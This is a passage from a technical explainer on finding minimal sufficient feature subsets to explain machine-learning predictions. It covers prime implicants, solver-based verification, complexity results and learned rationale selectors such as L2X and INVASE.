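| Sufficient Input Subsets | $n(n+1)/2$ runs for the first subset, or 1,275 for 50 features | Sufficient for the chosen filler, and no single feature is removable | Average values |
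| Anchors | Often thousands of runs | High precision on random samples, with high probability | Similar words or "UNK", values from other rows, or parts of other images |
| Optimised mask | Many gradient steps | None after rounding | Random noise or another chosen distribution |
| Greedy region search | At most 910 runs to choose 10 of 50 regions | A fixed fraction of the best value, if the set function is submodular or close to it | Black regions |
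| Greedy PIG | 2,000 gradient steps in the photograph test | None in general | Blends of the input with grey |

Most of the effort goes into finding a small subset, since checking one takes few model runs. With a fixed filler, one run is enough. With random fillers, 59 fresh draws that all leave the prediction unchanged are enough to conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that the precision is above 95 percent.

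But a subset that passes with one filler may fail with another. Carter and colleagues chose average values partly because replacing a word with zeros, or deleting it, changed their model's output more. If the other features can take a continuous range of values, no finite number of tests can establish that a subset passes with every filler.

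## Can it be proved that a subset is enough?

Proving that a subset is sufficient means showing that no values of the other features can change the prediction, including values nobody would think to sample. This is possible because a trained model is a fixed formula, so a computer can reason about all its inputs at once instead of running the model on each one.

Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, develop the idea with a small model that decides college admissions. It has four yes-or-no features: whether the applicant passed the entrance exam ($E$), is applying for the first time ($F$), has a high grade average ($G$) and has work experience ($W$). The model admits an applicant if

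$$E \wedge (\neg F \vee G \vee W)$$

is true, where $\wedge$ means "and", $\vee$ means "or" and $\neg$ means "not". Everyone has to pass the exam and also meet one of three further conditions: having applied before, having a high average or having work experience.

An implicant is a combination of conditions that guarantees the decision, and it is prime if removing any condition would break that guarantee. For example, passing the exam, having applied before and having a high average together form an implicant for admission, but not a prime one, because the first two are enough. Admission has three prime implicants, each combining a passed exam with a previous application, a high average or work experience. Refusal has two prime implicants, which are failing the exam and being a first-time applicant with neither a high average nor work experience.

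A sufficient reason is a prime implicant that the applicant satisfies. Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but his average is low. He has two sufficient reasons: his exam pass together with his earlier application, and his exam pass together with his work experience. Susan is a first-time applicant with a high average and no work experience, so her only sufficient reason is her exam pass together with her high average. Sufficient reasons are the subset-minimal sufficient subsets under the strict test. Many papers call them abductive explanations, after abduction, the search for hypotheses that account for an observation.

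The full list of reasons can reveal more than any one of them. Darwiche and Hirth's second model also admits applicants who passed the exam and come from a rich hometown. Susan meets both conditions, so the exam and her hometown together form a second reason for her admission. She would be admitted wherever she came from, because her average secures her place. But the second reason proves that hometown decides the outcome for some applicants. Otherwise the exam would guarantee admission by itself, and the pair would not be minimal. The full list would likewise reveal the lender's rule about district, which may not appear in a single subset.

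Darwiche and Hirth find all the reasons by compiling the model into a Boolean circuit that gives the same output as the model for every input, then computing the reasons from the circuit. This works for some kinds of models, including Bayesian networks with discrete features. In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) expected that computing one subset at a time with an automated solver would scale better.

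### The deletion algorithm

The standard algorithm starts with every feature fixed at its value in the input and tries to free them one at a time. After it frees a feature, a solver checks whether any combination of values for the free features changes the prediction. If one does, the algorithm fixes the feature again and keeps it in the subset. If the solver proves that none does, the feature stays free.

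Suppose the algorithm tries to free Greg's features in the order exam, earlier application, average, work experience. If it frees the exam, he could fail it and be refused, so the exam stays in the subset. It can free both his earlier application and his average, because the exam and work experience still guarantee admission. Freeing work experience as well would allow a first-time applicant with a low average and no experience, whom the model refuses, so the algorithm returns $\{E, W\}$. In the reverse order, it frees work experience while the earlier application is still fixed, and it returns $\{E, F\}$.

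Both results are subset-minimal, as is any subset the algorithm returns. The algorithm keeps a feature only if the solver finds a counterexample, which is an input that gets a different prediction but matches the original on all the other features still fixed at that point. Once the algorithm frees a feature, it never fixes it again, so the counterexample also matches the original on the rest of the final subset. The final subset would therefore be insufficient without the kept feature.

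With $n$ features, the algorithm needs $n$ solver calls, far fewer than the number of subsets. If the solver runs out of time on a call, keeping the feature is safe because the subset remains sufficient, though it may not be minimal.

The order affects the size of the subset. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2025) measured this for a network that classifies handwritten digits of 784 pixels. The subsets averaged 231 pixels when the algorithm took the pixels in order, 176 when Shapley values set the order, and 153 when it began with the pixels that affected the output least. Attribution scores are safer here than in top-$k$ selection, because a bad ranking can make the subset larger but not insufficient.

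### What the solver does

Solvers work on logical and arithmetic constraints, so the first step is to translate the model into that form. Ignatiev and colleagues did this for XGBoost, a widely used method for building ensembles of decision trees. In their example, which classifies animals, one tree adds −0.0547 to the score of its class if the animal has a tail and 0.0079 if it doesn't. With $r_1$ for the tree's output, this becomes two constraints:

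$$\text{tail} \rightarrow r_1 = -0.0547, \qquad \neg\,\text{tail} \rightarrow r_1 = 0.0079$$

Larger trees need one constraint for each path from the root to a leaf, and the score of a class is the sum of its trees' outputs. To test a subset, one fixes the values of its features and adds the condition that another class has the highest score. If the solver proves that no input meets all these constraints, the subset is sufficient.

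For neural networks, a verifier usually combines two techniques. The first is to compute bounds. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* uses a toy network that takes three features between 0 and 1 and predicts class 2 for the input (0,1,1). If features 2 and 3 are fixed at 1 and feature 1 varies, a neuron that computes $2x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3$ outputs between 3 and 5. Carrying such ranges through to the last layer gives a score between 15 and 22 for class 1 and between 46 and 55 for class 2. Since class 2's lowest possible score is above class 1's highest, the network always predicts class 2, and features 2 and 3 are sufficient.

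If the ranges overlap, the verifier splits the problem into cases. In a ReLU network, each neuron outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, or zero if the sum is negative. Once a case fixes which neurons output zero, the rest of the network is linear and much easier to analyse. The number of cases can double with each neuron, so the verifier needs good bounds to eliminate most of them early.

### Hitting sets

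Every minimal sufficient subset shares a feature with, or "hits", every minimal contrastive subset, so computer scientists call the link between them hitting-set duality. Greg's minimal sufficient subsets are $\{E,F\}$ and $\{E,W\}$, so his minimal contrastive subsets are $\{E\}$ and $\{F,W\}$. He would have been refused if he had failed the exam, or if he had been a first-time applicant without work experience.

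A feature that belongs to every sufficient subset, like the exam, is a contrastive subset by itself. Darwiche and Hirth prove that changing exactly one such feature always reverses a yes-or-no decision, but changing two may not. For example, suppose a model outputs 1 exactly when $x_3 = 1$ and $x_1 = x_2$. At (1,1,1), changing any one feature reverses the output, but changing features 1 and 2 together leaves it at 1.

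The link also gives a way to find a smallest sufficient subset, which the deletion algorithm can miss:

1. Find a smallest set of features that shares at least one feature with each contrastive subset found so far. At the start, this is the empty set.
2. Use the solver to test whether that set is sufficient. If it is, stop.
3. Otherwise, the solver has found a counterexample. The features in which it differs from the original input are a new contrastive subset, so add them to the collection and repeat.

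The candidate that passes must be a smallest sufficient subset, since every sufficient subset shares a feature with every contrastive subset and so can't be smaller than the candidate. For Greg, the empty set might fail first, with a failed exam as the counterexample. The next candidate, $\{E\}$, fails because of a first-time applicant without work experience, and the one after that, $\{E,F\}$ or $\{E,W\}$, passes.

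The number of rounds can be very large. In the majority vote over 11 features, all of them yes, a sufficient subset needs six features, so the search has to rule out every set of five. A counterexample to a set of five changes all six of the other features, so it rules out only that set of five. The search therefore needs a separate round for each of the 462 sets. The deletion algorithm needs only 11 solver calls and in this case also returns a smallest subset, but it doesn't prove that there is no smaller one.

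### How hard the problem is

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the work of solving them grows with the size of the input in the worst case. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. The NP-complete problems are the hardest of these, and nobody knows a fast algorithm for any of them.

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, give results for ReLU networks and the question of whether a sufficient subset of at most a given size exists:

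- With a fixed baseline, the problem is NP-complete. One run of the network checks any proposed subset, and the difficulty lies entirely in the number of subsets.
- If the prediction has to hold for every filler in a region, the problem is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete. This class contains questions of the form "is there a subset such that every filler keeps the prediction?" Checking even one proposed subset is hard, because it requires a search through the fillers.
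- With random filler, the problem is $\text{NP}^{\text{PP}}$-hard, which means that the search over subsets comes on top of computing a probability over all the fillers.

Finding a sufficient subset remains hard in the worst case even if it can be somewhat larger than the smallest one. For a fixed baseline or random filler, it is NP-hard to guarantee a subset within a factor of $n^{1-\epsilon}$ of the smallest, for any $\epsilon$ above 0. Returning all $n$ features is within a factor of $n$ if the smallest subset isn't empty, so the hardness result rules out nearly every useful guarantee. For the strict test over a region, the corresponding factor is $n^{1/2-\epsilon}$.

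*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) warns against concluding from such theorems that the problems are hopeless. Deciding whether a logical formula can be true is also NP-complete, yet modern solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables. This is a good reason to try solvers here, but they have to be tested on each kind of model. The theorems do explain why most software aims for a subset-minimal set, which takes only $n$ solver calls, though each call may still be hard.

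Proving that a subset is enough can be much easier for simpler models. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) compare single models with ensembles, which combine the votes of several models. In the table, "fast" means that the computation time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The results are for yes-or-no features, and those for Shapley values also rely on the features being independent.

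| Model | Check whether a subset is sufficient | Find a smallest sufficient subset | Find a smallest contrastive subset | Compute exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | fast | NP-complete | fast | fast |
| Linear model | fast | fast | fast | #P-complete |
| Ensemble of either | coNP-complete | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete | NP-complete | #P-hard |

(coNP is the counterpart of NP in which a computer can quickly check a counterexample. #P contains problems of counting solutions, which are believed to be harder than anything else in the table.)

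Whether scores or subsets are easier to compute depends on the model. For a decision tree, exact Shapley values are easy to compute and a smallest sufficient subset is hard to find. The reverse is true for a linear model.

Sufficiency is easy to prove for a linear model because each free feature can lower the score by a fixed maximum amount, whatever the other features do. Suppose the score is 4 above the decision threshold, four features can each lower it by at most 1, and a fifth can lower it by at most 4. Freeing the four small ones uses up exactly the whole margin, so the fifth feature alone is sufficient. Freeing the fifth first also uses up the margin, so the other four must stay in the subset. Both subsets are minimal, but freeing the features with the smallest effects first always gives a subset of the smallest possible size.

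In a decision tree, a subset is sufficient if its values block every path to a leaf with a different prediction. This is easy to check, and it is also easy to delete unneeded features one at a time. Finding the fewest features that block all of these paths is NP-complete because it is another hitting-set problem.

Anyone can read off the path that an input takes through a decision tree, but the path can be much longer than necessary. Suppose a tree for the admissions model checks the exam, earlier applications, the average and work experience in that order. For a first-time applicant who passed the exam and has a low average but some work experience, the path lists all four features, although the exam and work experience are sufficient. Adding more alternatives before work experience would lengthen the path, but the same two features would still be sufficient. Marques-Silva cites evidence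 that such redundancy has no upper limit, and concludes that models considered interpretable need these explanations too.

The problems remain hard for ensembles even if every model is tiny. Two linear models are enough to make them hard, though several of the problems are tractable for a few trees. With three trees of 50 leaves each, a computer can check all 125,000 combinations of leaves, but each additional tree of this size multiplies that number by 50. For linear models, two conditions can together require a weighted sum to be at least $T$ and at most $T$. Deciding whether some choice of features adds up to exactly $T$ is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete.

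Additive models fall in between. They add up one function per feature, and the functions can be curves. According to *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025), finding a smallest sufficient subset is fast if each feature has only a handful of possible values, because a computer can try them all to find each function's lowest point. If the features are continuous, it is still fast when the functions are splines (smooth curves made of polynomial pieces), but hard when they are neural networks or boosted trees, because even finding the lowest point of one such function is hard.

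### How far verification reaches

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* speeds up deletion with a method called abstraction and refinement. It merges neurons that behave alike into a smaller network, whose output is a range that always contains the original network's output. A subset that is sufficient for the smaller network is therefore also sufficient for the original. The reverse doesn't always hold, because merging widens the ranges. In the toy example, feature 3 alone is sufficient for the original network, but the smaller network gives a range of 4 to 28 for class 1 and 17 to 59 for class 2. These ranges overlap, so the test is inconclusive.

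When that happens, the algorithm runs the original network on the counterexample from the small network. If the original prediction also changes, the feature has to stay in the subset. If it doesn't, the counterexample came from the merging, so the algorithm splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. The first attempt uses 10 percent of the neurons, and each refinement adds another 10 percent. In the toy network, partly undoing the merge gives output ranges of 8 to 22 for class 1 and 37 to 55 for class 2, which proves that feature 3 is sufficient.

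Bassan, Elboher and colleagues tested the method on three small image classifiers. The one for digits has several layers of 200 neurons, and the other two are convolutional networks for everyday objects (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The table gives the average time to finish and the average subset size at a time limit of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 seconds respectively.

| Images | Largest change to each free pixel | Time with ordinary deletion | Time with abstraction | Pixels kept by ordinary deletion | Pixels kept with abstraction |
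|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.01 | 208 s | 122 s | 409 of 784 | 204 of 784 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 449 of 1,024 | 308 of 1,024 |
| Traffic signs | 0.01 | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 502 of 1,024 | 231 of 1,024 |

The two methods would reach the same subset if they ran to the end, so their subsets differ in size because of the time limit. Explaining one traffic sign still took almost three hours. These networks are also far smaller than commonly used image classifiers, and the traffic-sign network was only 84.8 percent accurate.

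Deletion also repeats a lot of work, since each call to the verifier checks the same network on nearly the same input. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) save the conflicts a verifier finds during a call, which are combinations of active and inactive neurons that no relevant input can produce. A conflict remains valid for any later call that allows fewer inputs, but it may not hold for one that allows more.

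This restriction limits the benefit for explanations, because each successful deletion frees another feature and so allows more inputs. Conflicts carry over only after a failure, when the search could not free a whole group of pixels and tries a smaller group. In a test on 1,000 traffic signs, only 70 produced reusable conflicts. For those 70, reuse reduced the average subset from 848.5 to 844.2 features, though after about 20 seconds the search tended to progress faster with reuse than without. The largest speedup in the paper, a factor of 1.9, was for checking a spacecraft controller.

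Changing the model has helped more than speeding up the verifier. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, from February 2026, finds smallest sufficient subsets for models that add up the outputs of one small neural network per feature. A verifier bounds how far each small network can push the total towards the other class, and tightens these bounds until the features can be ranked. As in the linear case, the features with the largest possible effects form a smallest sufficient subset. A binary search finds how many of them are necessary, so with $n$ features the verifier runs on the full model only about $\log_2 n$ times.

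The subsets averaged 4.0 features for breast cancer data, 3.8 for credit data and 5.6 for FICO HELOC, a dataset about home loans. Finding them took an average of 36, 133 and 318 seconds, respectively. Deletion with a good ordering nearly matched the subset size on the credit data, with 3.8 features, but took 408 seconds. It kept 16.3 features on the breast cancer data and 9.5 on FICO HELOC, where it was faster, at 250 seconds.

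These models can't represent interactions, such as a debt that matters only if income is low. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues proved in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (November 2026) that allowing interactions makes the problem $\Sigma_2^P$-hard again, even if each small network takes at most a fixed number of features. The old argument fails because two networks may share a feature, and the value that is worst for one may be good for the other.

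They offer two ways around this. The first is a stricter definition, strong sufficiency, under which each small network gets its own copy of the free features. In their example, feature 2 is free and two networks use it. When it is 0 they output −2 and 3, and when it is 1 they output 3 and −2, so the total is always 1 and the prediction doesn't change. With separate copies, the first network's copy can be 0 while the second's is 1, so both output −2 and the total is −4. Features 1 and 3 are therefore sufficient but not strongly sufficient. Strongly sufficient subsets are always sufficient, and a smallest one is much easier to find, but it may include features that the ordinary definition doesn't require.

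The second way is to train models in which interactions link only small groups of features. Treating each group as a unit restores the additive structure, so the algorithm again finds a smallest subset in the ordinary sense. On all nine tabular datasets with interactions between pairs of features, these subsets were smaller on average than those from deletion, and the algorithm was the fastest on seven. For the home loans, it kept 21 percent of the features and took 710 seconds, while the better of two deletion orders kept 55 percent and took 2,991 seconds. With the stricter definition, the subsets were the smallest on only four of the nine datasets.

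The algorithm has to consider every subset of every group of interacting features, so larger groups quickly become a problem. On a bike-sharing dataset, it solved every case when up to three features could interact but had much more difficulty with four.

### Checking other explanations

A solver can also check subsets that come from other methods. Ignatiev and colleagues call an explanation optimistic if some input matches it but gets a different prediction, and pessimistic if it contains an unneeded feature. They checked explanations of XGBoost models on five datasets. Anchors gave optimistic explanations for more than 99 percent of inputs on two datasets and for more than 80 percent on two others. LIME often gave more pessimistic explanations than Anchors, but neither method consistently gave fewer optimistic ones.

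Their animal classifier predicts that a pit viper is a reptile. Anchors gives four conditions as sufficient for this prediction: no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins. The toad in the same dataset also meets all four, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The solver's subset has six conditions: no feathers, no milk, no fins, no legs, a backbone and a tail. With these fixed, the model predicts a reptile for every possible combination of the other features.

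These figures count any explanation with at least one exception, even a rare one, and Anchors allows rare exceptions. But a user who reads the rule as a guarantee would usually be wrong.

The results for neural networks look equally bad. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, the subsets from Anchors were sufficient for 25 percent of digits, 3 percent of CIFAR-10 images and 17 percent of traffic signs, even though the other pixels could change only by the tiny amounts in the table above. For the SIS algorithm, the figures were 22, 0 and 6 percent. Anchors took about a second or less per image. SIS took 323 seconds for digits, which was slower than the proof, but it was faster than the proof for the other two datasets.

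The figure of 25 percent is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiment by Bassan, Eliav and Gur, in which an adversarial search over much larger changes found no counterexample for 97.5 percent of the Anchors subsets for digits. Differences between the networks may explain much of the gap. An adversarial search can also overstate the share of sufficient subsets by missing counterexamples, while a verifier that relies on approximate bounds can understate it by failing to prove that a sufficient subset is sufficient. For a given network, the true share may lie between the results of the two tests.

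Sampling can fail even for additive models, where people often trust plots of each feature's effect. A narrow dip between two sampled values is enough to break the guarantee. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* repeated its search with 1,000 evenly spaced values per feature in place of the verifier. This took 5 to 7 seconds and gave smaller subsets, but the verifier confirmed only 31 percent of them for the credit data and 25 percent for the home loans.

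### Are proved subsets too large?

The most common complaint about proved subsets is that they are too long. Elsaleh and colleagues, who let the free pixels take any value, got more than 840 features for a traffic sign. Nobody can take in a list that long, although a picture of the pixels may still be readable.

Restricting the fillers to a small region around the input makes the subsets smaller. For the digit network, they averaged 219 pixels when each free pixel could change by up to 0.012, and 59 when the limit was 0.007. But the guarantee is much weaker, since a change of 0.01 is less than three of the 256 shades of grey in a typical image. If no change of that size can alter the prediction, even the empty set is sufficient. A subset found this way mostly shows where the network is sensitive to tiny changes, rather than what makes the image a 7.

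Another remedy is the random-filler test, which tolerates rare counterexamples. Under this test, however, deletion no longer guarantees a subset-minimal result. Bassan, Huang and Katz note that finding a subset-minimal set of this kind is NP-hard even for a single decision tree, whereas finding one under the strict test is fast. They show that finding a subset-minimal explanation of the whole model is fast even for neural networks if the probabilities come from a fixed dataset, but this doesn't help someone who wants to know about one prediction.

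The other objection is that the strict test counts inputs that can't exist. Some exceptions, like the toad, are real, but a solver can also use a feathered animal that gives milk. The usual reply is to add known facts about the world as constraints, so that the solver considers only fillers that satisfy them. Some of these constraints are routine. For example, if a table's colour column becomes three yes-or-no features for red, green and blue, the encoding by Ignatiev and colleagues requires exactly one of them to be true.

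Domain constraints can only remove counterexamples, so every sufficient subset remains sufficient, though some features may become unnecessary. Deletion still works. But the constraints can make an explanation misleading about the model. Suppose the college lets people reapply only if they have already passed the exam. Greg's earlier application now implies that he passed, so it is sufficient for admission by itself, and $\{F\}$ replaces $\{E,F\}$ as a minimal subset. As with the spending that tracked income, this explanation is true of real applicants, but it leaves out the exam, which the model requires.

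The proof also depends on the constraints being true. If the college later lets someone reapply without taking the exam, the model will reject that person, even though the explanation guaranteed admission to everyone who had applied before.

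## Can a network learn to pick the subset?

Search and proof start from scratch for every input, so the thousands of model runs that SIS can need for one review don't help with the next. Someone with many predictions to explain can instead train a selector, a network that reads an input and picks the subset in one pass. The selector trains alongside a predictor, a second network that predicts the label from only the chosen features. Training favours choices that improve the predictor's performance, so the selector doesn't need examples of correct subsets.

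### Rationales for beer reviews

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola introduced this design in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016). They wanted a text model to give a rationale with each prediction, meaning a few words of the input, preferably in whole phrases, that are enough to make the prediction. Their main task was to predict how a reviewer rated a beer's appearance, smell or palate.

The selector gives each word a probability of being kept, and a random draw then decides which words the predictor receives. Let $z_t$ be 1 if word $t$ stays and 0 if it goes, let $y$ be the true rating, and let $\hat y$ be the rating that the predictor gives from the kept words. Training minimises the average of

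$$\text{cost}(z) = (\hat y - y)^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

The first term penalises a wrong rating, the second penalises every kept word, and the third penalises every switch between keeping and dropping. Keeping six consecutive words from the middle of a review incurs a penalty of $6\lambda_1 + 2\lambda_2$, whereas keeping six scattered words incurs $6\lambda_1 + 12\lambda_2$.

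The networks learned only from the ratings, but about 1,000 reviews also had labels showing which aspect each sentence describes. When the selector kept 14 percent of the text for appearance, 96.3 percent of the kept words came from sentences about appearance. When it kept 7 percent for smell and 7 percent for palate, the figures were 95.1 and 80.2 percent. Lei and colleagues also tried keeping a similar amount of text by ranking words by their attention weights, a kind of attribution score. This gave lower figures of 80.6 percent for appearance, 88.4 percent for smell and 65.3 percent for palate. The test is loose, since a word can be in the right sentence and still be useless for predicting the rating.

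A subset can also predict better than the full text. In a second task, the model had to find similar questions on a forum for users of the Ubuntu operating system. Its mean average precision, a measure of how high the truly similar questions rank, was 53.0 with the full body of the question and 55.6 with a third of the words. The bodies contain a lot of irrelevant detail, and the titles alone gave 60.0.

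### What the two networks optimise

*Have We Learned to Explain?* writes the objective in a general form that covers most later methods:

$$\max \ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\ \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q_{\text{sel}}(s \mid x)}\Bigl[\log q_{\text{pred}}\bigl(y \mid m(x,s)\bigr) - \lambda R(s)\Bigr]$$

The selector $q_{\text{sel}}$ produces a mask $s$ of zeros and ones, and $m(x,s)$ is the input with filler in place of the dropped features. The first term is the log-probability the predictor assigns to the label $y$. The penalty $R(s)$ is usually the number of features kept.

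The weight $\lambda$ is the penalty for each selected feature. Suppose that the predictor gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 from one feature, 0.9 from two and 0.95 from three. The second feature raises the log-probability by 0.41 and the third by 0.05. At $\lambda = 0.1$, only the second gain exceeds the penalty, so the best choice is two features. But if the full input also gives 0.95, only the set of three is sufficient in the statistical sense. Optimizing the objective therefore gives subsets that are nearly sufficient, and $\lambda$ determines how close they are to sufficiency.

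If the predictor outputs $p(y \mid x_S)$, maximising the first term minimises the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between $p(y \mid x)$ and $p(y \mid x_S)$. The KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and here it is zero exactly when the subset is statistically sufficient. The predictor can fail to output $p(y \mid x_S)$ because of encoding, where it learns to infer the label from which features the selector chose.

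### Getting a gradient through a yes-or-no choice

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts each parameter according to how a tiny change in it affects the loss. Raising a word's probability from 0.50 to 0.51 rarely changes the randomly drawn mask, and if the mask doesn't change, neither does the loss. The gradient through any one mask is therefore zero, even though the average loss over all masks depends on the probability. For a 200-word review, computing that average exactly would require evaluating the loss on $2^{200}$ masks.

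Lei and colleagues avoided this with a method known as REINFORCE, which relies on the identity

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_z[\text{cost}(z)] = \mathbb{E}_z\bigl[\text{cost}(z)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z \mid x)\bigr]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the selector's parameters. The right-hand side is an average over masks, so a few random masks are enough to estimate it. It also needs only the value of the cost, and never its derivative with respect to the mask.

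The gradient estimate is noisy. Suppose the selector keeps a word with probability 0.5, and let $\theta$ be the log-odds of keeping it. The loss is 0.3 if the word stays and 1.0 if it goes. The true gradient with respect to $\theta$ is −0.175, so gradient descent should make the word more likely to stay. But a draw that keeps the word gives an estimate of 0.15, and a draw that drops it gives −0.5. These average to the true gradient, but half of the draws push the probability the wrong way. The problem is worse in a long text, because hundreds of choices share one loss, which doesn't show how much each choice contributed. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) attributes the high variance of this method to the huge number of possible rationales.

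*INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) uses the same kind of estimator but makes it less noisy. It adds a third network, the baseline, which predicts the label from all the features, and subtracts the baseline's loss from the predictor's. The baseline's loss doesn't depend on the mask, so subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged. If the baseline's loss is 0.2 in the example above, the two estimates become 0.05 and −0.4, which still average −0.175 but are closer together. The average difference between the two losses also estimates the KL divergence, which measures how much masking worsens the prediction.

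This arrangement is called actor–critic training, after a reinforcement learning technique in which one network chooses actions and another evaluates them. INVASE's selector makes a separate random choice for each feature, so the number of selected features can differ between inputs. After training, it keeps the features whose selection probability is above 0.5.

### Blending instead of choosing

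L2X (Learning to Explain), the 2018 method by Chen, Song and colleagues, replaces the yes-or-no choice during training with a smooth approximation. The user fixes the number of features $k$, and L2X aims to maximise the mutual information $I(X_S; Y)$ between the chosen features and the output. The mutual information cannot be computed directly for a complicated model, but the average log-probability that any predictor gives to the output is, up to a constant, a lower bound on it. The bound is exact when the predictor outputs the true conditional distribution. Training both networks to raise the bound gives the general objective again, with a limit on size instead of the penalty.

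To pick one feature at random with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, L2X draws a noise value $G_i$ for each feature from a fixed distribution (the Gumbel distribution) and computes

$$C_i = \frac{\exp\{(\log p_i + G_i)/T\}}{\sum_j \exp\{(\log p_j + G_j)/T\}}$$

The entries of $C$ are positive and sum to 1. As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, one entry approaches 1 and the others approach 0, and the probability that feature $i$ has the entry approaching 1 is exactly $p_i$. The noise doesn't depend on the selector, so $C$ changes smoothly with the probabilities and ordinary gradients can pass through it. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the noise set to zero, a temperature of 1 returns the three probabilities, while a temperature of 0.1, the value used in the paper, makes the first entry greater than 0.9999. This smooth version of a random choice is called the Concrete distribution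 or Gumbel-softmax.

L2X draws $k$ such vectors, takes the largest value for each feature, and multiplies the input by the result, so the filler is zero. The draws are independent, so they can pick the same feature twice. If two features each have probability 1/2 and $k$ is 2, this happens half the time, and the predictor then receives one feature instead of two. *Reparameterizable Subset Sampling via Continuous Relaxations* (2019) points out this flaw and replaces the separate draws with a smooth way of sampling a whole subset.

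To explain a new input, L2X ranks the features by the selector's weights and keeps the top $k$. So it also scores features, but its training rewards scores whose top features are informative together. For the lender that requires one proof of means and one proof of reliability, L2X would favour a pair such as salary and a guarantor, whereas Shapley values rank salary and savings highest.

Chen, Song and colleagues tested L2X by running the original model on only the selected features. With ten words per film review, out of an average of 231, the model made the same prediction as on the full text for 90.8 percent of reviews. A network that distinguishes threes from eights made the same prediction as on the full image for 95.8 percent of images when given only 4 of the 49 patches.

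*Hide&Seek* (2026) reports less favourable results for L2X. It tested several methods on synthetic data whose relevant features are known. Each table cell gives the percentage of relevant features that a method found, followed by the percentage of its chosen features that were irrelevant.

| How the label depends on the features | INVASE | L2X | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two features | 100 / 0 | 30 / 70 | 64 / 36 | 19 / 81 |
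| Sum of four squares | 100 / 0 | 75 / 25 | 95 / 5 | 100 / 0 |
| One of these two rules, depending on a control-flow feature | 90 / 4 | 44 / 65 | 72 / 38 | 54 / 51 |

INVASE did best of the four but took 79 minutes, compared with three seconds for L2X. The last row exaggerates the errors of the other three methods, because the researchers made them pick five features for every input even though some inputs have only three relevant ones. Almost all of INVASE's misses in that row were the control-flow feature, and missing that feature is a symptom of encoding.

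The low score for L2X on the product of two features is harder to explain. On a very similar dataset, Chen, Song and colleagues found that L2X was among the best methods. They were explaining a trained network and measured how highly L2X ranked the relevant features, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, the results suggest that L2X's performance depends heavily on the setup.

### When both networks settle too early

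Joint training can also get stuck on a poor subset when neither network can improve unless the other changes first. Researchers call this interlocking. Suppose each beer review contains an opinion, which predicts the rating correctly 95 percent of the time, and a brand name, which does so 70 percent of the time. The selector may keep only one of them. If it happens to start with the brand, the predictor learns what each brand implies but not how to use opinions. Switching to opinions would then lower the accuracy from 70 percent to 50 percent, or chance, so the selector keeps choosing the brand and the predictor is never trained on opinions.

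The brand could be a spurious correlation, meaning that it predicts the ratings in this dataset but has nothing to do with the aspect being rated. The objective rewards any words that predict the label, whatever the reason. Lei and colleagues had this problem with the beer reviews, where the ratings of two aspects had an average correlation of 63.5 percent, so a model could predict the rating for smell from the sentence about taste. They dealt with it by filtering the data. For each aspect, they used a linear regression to predict its rating from the other four, and kept the roughly 80,000 to 90,000 reviews with the worst predictions.

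A rationale that consists of a spurious word can still be a good explanation of the model, even if it is a bad explanation of why the beer deserves its rating. If the predictor receives only the brand, then it did use the brand, and the rationale has exposed a fault that accuracy on similar data would have hidden.

*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) reports that the gradient from REINFORCE is so weak that a strong penalty on length or on switches can outweigh it, and the selector then keeps every word or none. Later versions often aim to keep a fixed share of the text instead. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023) describes a penalty that grows with the distance between the share of words kept and a target. With a target of 10 percent and a 200-word review, keeping no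 words incurs the same penalty as keeping 40. This prevents empty rationales, but it also discourages a one-word rationale when one word is enough.

Accuracy often drops as well. Treviso and Martins compared classifiers on film reviews from IMDB. A recurrent network that read the full text was right 91.8 percent of the time. The design of Lei and colleagues was right 87.0 percent of the time, below the 89.0 percent of a linear model that ignores word order. HardKuma, a 2019 design by Bastings and colleagues that lets gradients pass through the selection, reached 91.1 percent. On shorter film reviews, the full-text network reached 86.2 percent, the older design 82.0 and HardKuma 84.1. On news topics, all the methods were within a percentage point of each other.

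### Repairs for text

Some repairs keep the joint training and add another network. In the three-player game, which Yu, Chang and colleagues introduced in 2019, a second predictor is trained to infer the label from the words that the selector dropped, and the selector is penalised if this predictor succeeds. If the selector keeps only the brand, the second predictor can infer the label from the opinions, so the penalty pushes the selector to keep the opinions. To avoid the penalty, the selector has to keep all the evidence for the label, including redundant evidence that a minimal sufficient subset would leave out.

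Other fixes specifically target interlocking. A2R (2021) adds a predictor that receives every word, each with a weight, so it keeps learning about words that the selector currently ranks low. In 2022, Wei Liu and colleagues made the selector and predictor share the layers that process the text, and in 2023 they trained several selectors at once.

FRESH, the method that *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* proposes, gives up joint training altogether:

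1. Train a classifier on the full texts.
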